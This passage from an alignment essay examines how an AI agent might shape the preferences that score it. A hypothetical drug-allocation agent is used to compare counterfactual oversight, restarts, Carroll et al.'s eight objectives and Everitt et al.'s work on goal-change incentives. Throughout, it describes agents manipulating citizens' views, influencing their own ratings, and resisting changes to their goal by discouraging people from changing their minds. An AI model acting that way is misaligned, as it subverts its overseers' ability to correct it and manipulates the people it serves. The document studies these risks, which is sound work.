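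Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems with a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

However, a stepwise baseline also comes to include harm the agent caused. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact after that step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues project the actual and baseline states forward, so that the agent is penalized at once for damage that will come later. Restarted deliberations have no equivalent penalty. Suppose that in year 7 the agent writes a school textbook that praises the ranking by healthy years. Every later restart begins with the book already in schools, so the agent-free history from then on includes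 its effect on the children who read it.

Doing nothing can also be a bad default. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so an agent judged against that default would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. By year 8, the agent may be running most of the country's medical research and drug factories. If the counterfactual agent stops, the deliberators will spend their first years in a crisis that the actual citizens don't have, and the crisis will be worse at each restart as the country comes to depend more on the agent. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

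### What monthly restarts let in

Restarts keep the snapshot up to date, but small influences can add up. Suppose the odds that a citizen supports the old ranking start out even, and the agent's work raises them by 1% a month. After 120 months, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.01^120, or about 3.3, and support has risen from 50% to 77%. Support never rises by more than a quarter of a percentage point in a month, so someone who compared each month only with the one before might not notice.

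The table shows the position at the end of the tenth year, just before the next restart is due.

| Restarts | Greatest age of the snapshot | Influence already in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 months | None |
| Every five years | 60 months | Odds 1.8 times as high |
| Every year | 12 months | Odds 2.9 times as high |
| Every month | 1 month | Odds 3.3 times as high |

In every row, the snapshot's age in months and the months of the agent's influence in it add up to 120, so a snapshot that is one month more recent contains one more month of influence. Yearly restarts allow nearly as much influence as monthly ones, although the snapshot gets up to twelve times as old. The best interval depends on how fast verdicts become outdated compared with how fast the agent changes people's minds, and nobody has measured either rate for an agent like this one.

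The factor of 3.3 also depends on every month's influence pushing in the same direction. If each push were equally likely to go either way, the odds would typically change by a factor of only about 1.1 over ten years. Repeated restarts therefore require side effects to mostly cancel out, which is a demanding kind of stability. They did not cancel out in the recommender experiment, where users always became more interested in what they had already seen.

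### Asking someone in the present

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a hypothetical judge who is much closer to the actual world than the person in his 2012 proposal. Whenever the system needs guidance, it tosses a coin that comes up heads, say, 0.001% of the time. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults a person, who can take hours to answer. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. A system that made ten million decisions a day would consult someone about a hundred times a day.

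The counterfactual world differs from the actual one only by a coin toss, so the person knows about the drug, the shortage and the queue. Christiano considers it an advantage that the predicted judgment can change with the environment, provided the predictor knows about the changes. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes this arrangement as one in which people label a random sample of cases for as long as the system runs. The system can't tell in advance which cases a person will check, so the checked cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, whereas deliberators in an AI-free world never see an actual case.

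In year 8 of the drug example, the chance that people who have experienced the shortage prefer the new ranking is 0.9. A dose for a 60-year-old then scores 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 36.5, and a dose for a 20-year-old scores 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 20 = 22.5. Older patients get the early doses, as the citizens now want. Under the AI-free counterfactual, the scores were 5.7 and 44.5.

The loss of insulation is just as large. The person who might have to answer reads the news, may take the drug, and talks to people the agent has dealt with for years, so any of the agent's past influence can affect the answer. A decision can also influence its own rating, because Christiano allows the answer to come long after the system has acted. Designers could limit the person to a record made before the action, but the system supplies that record, and its wording could affect the rating. Kanwal and Tran mention experiments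 in which people were more willing to choose a treatment when its results were given as survival rates than as equivalent death rates.

The agent's motives depend on how far ahead it plans. If it chooses each action only for that action's own rating, it gains nothing by preparing people for later actions. If it plans for the total of all its ratings, a change in the citizens' views benefits it every time it acts afterwards. Christiano accepts that any form of oversight needs a system with no motive to cut people out, and that a counterfactual loop doesn't change this.

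### Eight ways to score people who change

Restarts and the counterfactual loop both favour what people think now over what they thought before or would have thought without the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask more generally which preferences an AI should satisfy when its actions can change them. In their model, a person can be in various states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the AI's actions affect which state comes next. The objectives they compare differ in which state's reward function is used to score each step.

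| Objective | Who scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the AI influenced them |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Holds people to wishes they may have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | Gives up improvements the AI could bring, and can still reward influence |
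| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, and the AI doesn't plan ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to know which one that is |
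| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the first three with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would always want them if he came to believe them. Under real-time reward, the AI gets −100 for showing him the first one and +100 for each one after that, so converting him produces a net gain by the third step. Under final reward, converting him produces a gain even if there is only one step. Under initial reward, the AI leaves Bob alone if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts out as a believer and later happens to lose interest, the AI tries to convert him back.

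They add that regularly relearning a person's preferences may not help, because someone who has been converted will ask to stay that way. Restarts have the same problem. If the agent has converted Bob by March, every snapshot from April onward will contain a believer.

The natural-shifts objective is the closest to an AI-free verdict, and Carroll and colleagues place the path-specific method under it. They illustrate the objective's weakness with Derek, who has always dreamed of being a poet but won't become one unless an AI pushes him. Without the AI he would keep dreaming, so the objective rewards pushing him. Once he is a poet he dislikes it, and by his own judgment he loses 10 at every step. The objective doesn't count this loss because it scores the outcome by the preferences of a Derek who has never been a poet.

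Under ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, a policy passes if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. The AI then picks one of these policies that it couldn't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another.

In the drug example, inaction delivers no doses, and both rankings give every dose a positive score. So the AI could give all the doses to the young, all to the old, or any mixture, and ParetoUD gives no basis for choosing between these options. Now suppose citizens could also come to believe that it is wrong to extend life at all. Any dose is worse than none by that standard, so adding this opinion, which perhaps nobody holds yet, would leave inaction as the only option ParetoUD allows.

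Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI already knows people's preferences and how they change, which favors the objectives. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

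Later work has focused on how preferences change. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent answers if people have thought things through, and using methods designed to resist noise if their answers vary at random. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people, and the structure of their social ties.

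Kanwal and Tran go further and abandon neutrality. They consider influence on preferences unavoidable and not always bad, so they want to set standards for how preferences develop. For instance, the resulting values should be coherent, and people should endorse them on reflection, understand the relevant facts and be protected from manipulation.

Unlike counterfactual learning, this would distinguish citizens who revised the ranking after watching the shortage from citizens whom the agent had talked into a revision with misleading figures. Only the first group would meet the standards. But designers would have to write down the standards, including a definition of manipulation, and the agent would gain from any view it could instil without technically breaking them.

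### Letting people replace the learning process

Any agent whose goal changes over time may have a reason to resist the change. Suppose this month's verdict is the old ranking. The agent can't alter that verdict, but if it expects next month's restart to produce the new ranking, it can foresee starting to give doses to 60-year-olds, which it currently rates at only 5. It therefore has a reason to discourage the citizens from changing their minds.

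Everitt and colleagues describe a way to remove this motive. The agent plans as if its current goal would guide all its future actions, even though that goal may change. It then gains nothing by preventing or causing a change. On their board with rocks and diamonds, an agent that takes future changes of goal into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores those changes doesn't avoid the user or flip the numbers itself, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

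An agent that ignores future changes is easy to correct but prepares poorly for corrections. It might build a rock collection and then have to clear it away. A counterfactual learner does prepare, because it expects to learn more about its goal, but it can miss a correction like the citizens' new ranking. Everitt and colleagues combine the two approaches in an agent that learns its goal counterfactually but plans as if nobody will ever replace the learning process. If that process causes problems, users can swap it for one that always returns the currently installed reward function, which they can edit directly.

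In year 8 of the drug example, the counterfactual process gives the new ranking a weight of about 0.02. The citizens could install the new ranking and replace the process. The new ranking's weight would then become 1, older patients would get the early doses, and the agent would have had no reason to stop the citizens.

It would have no reason to stop anyone else either. A government that wanted the drug for its own supporters could replace the process as easily as the citizens could, so someone would have to decide who may replace it and guard that power by other means. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two ways of planning depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let users change it.

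The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. A public ranking would break this assumption. If people over 55 moved abroad when they saw the new ranking coming, or hospitals hired staff to suit the old one, the ranking itself would change the country, and the agent could have a reason to alter the ranking to produce those effects.

Replacing the process lets in all the influence that has built up by then, as a restart does, but people choose when to do it. They can leave the insulated process alone while it works and step in when they see it going wrong, as they might after watching every dose go to the young for two years. This is better than a fixed schedule when the fault is that visible. If opinions shift by 1% a month, however, people may never see a reason to step in.
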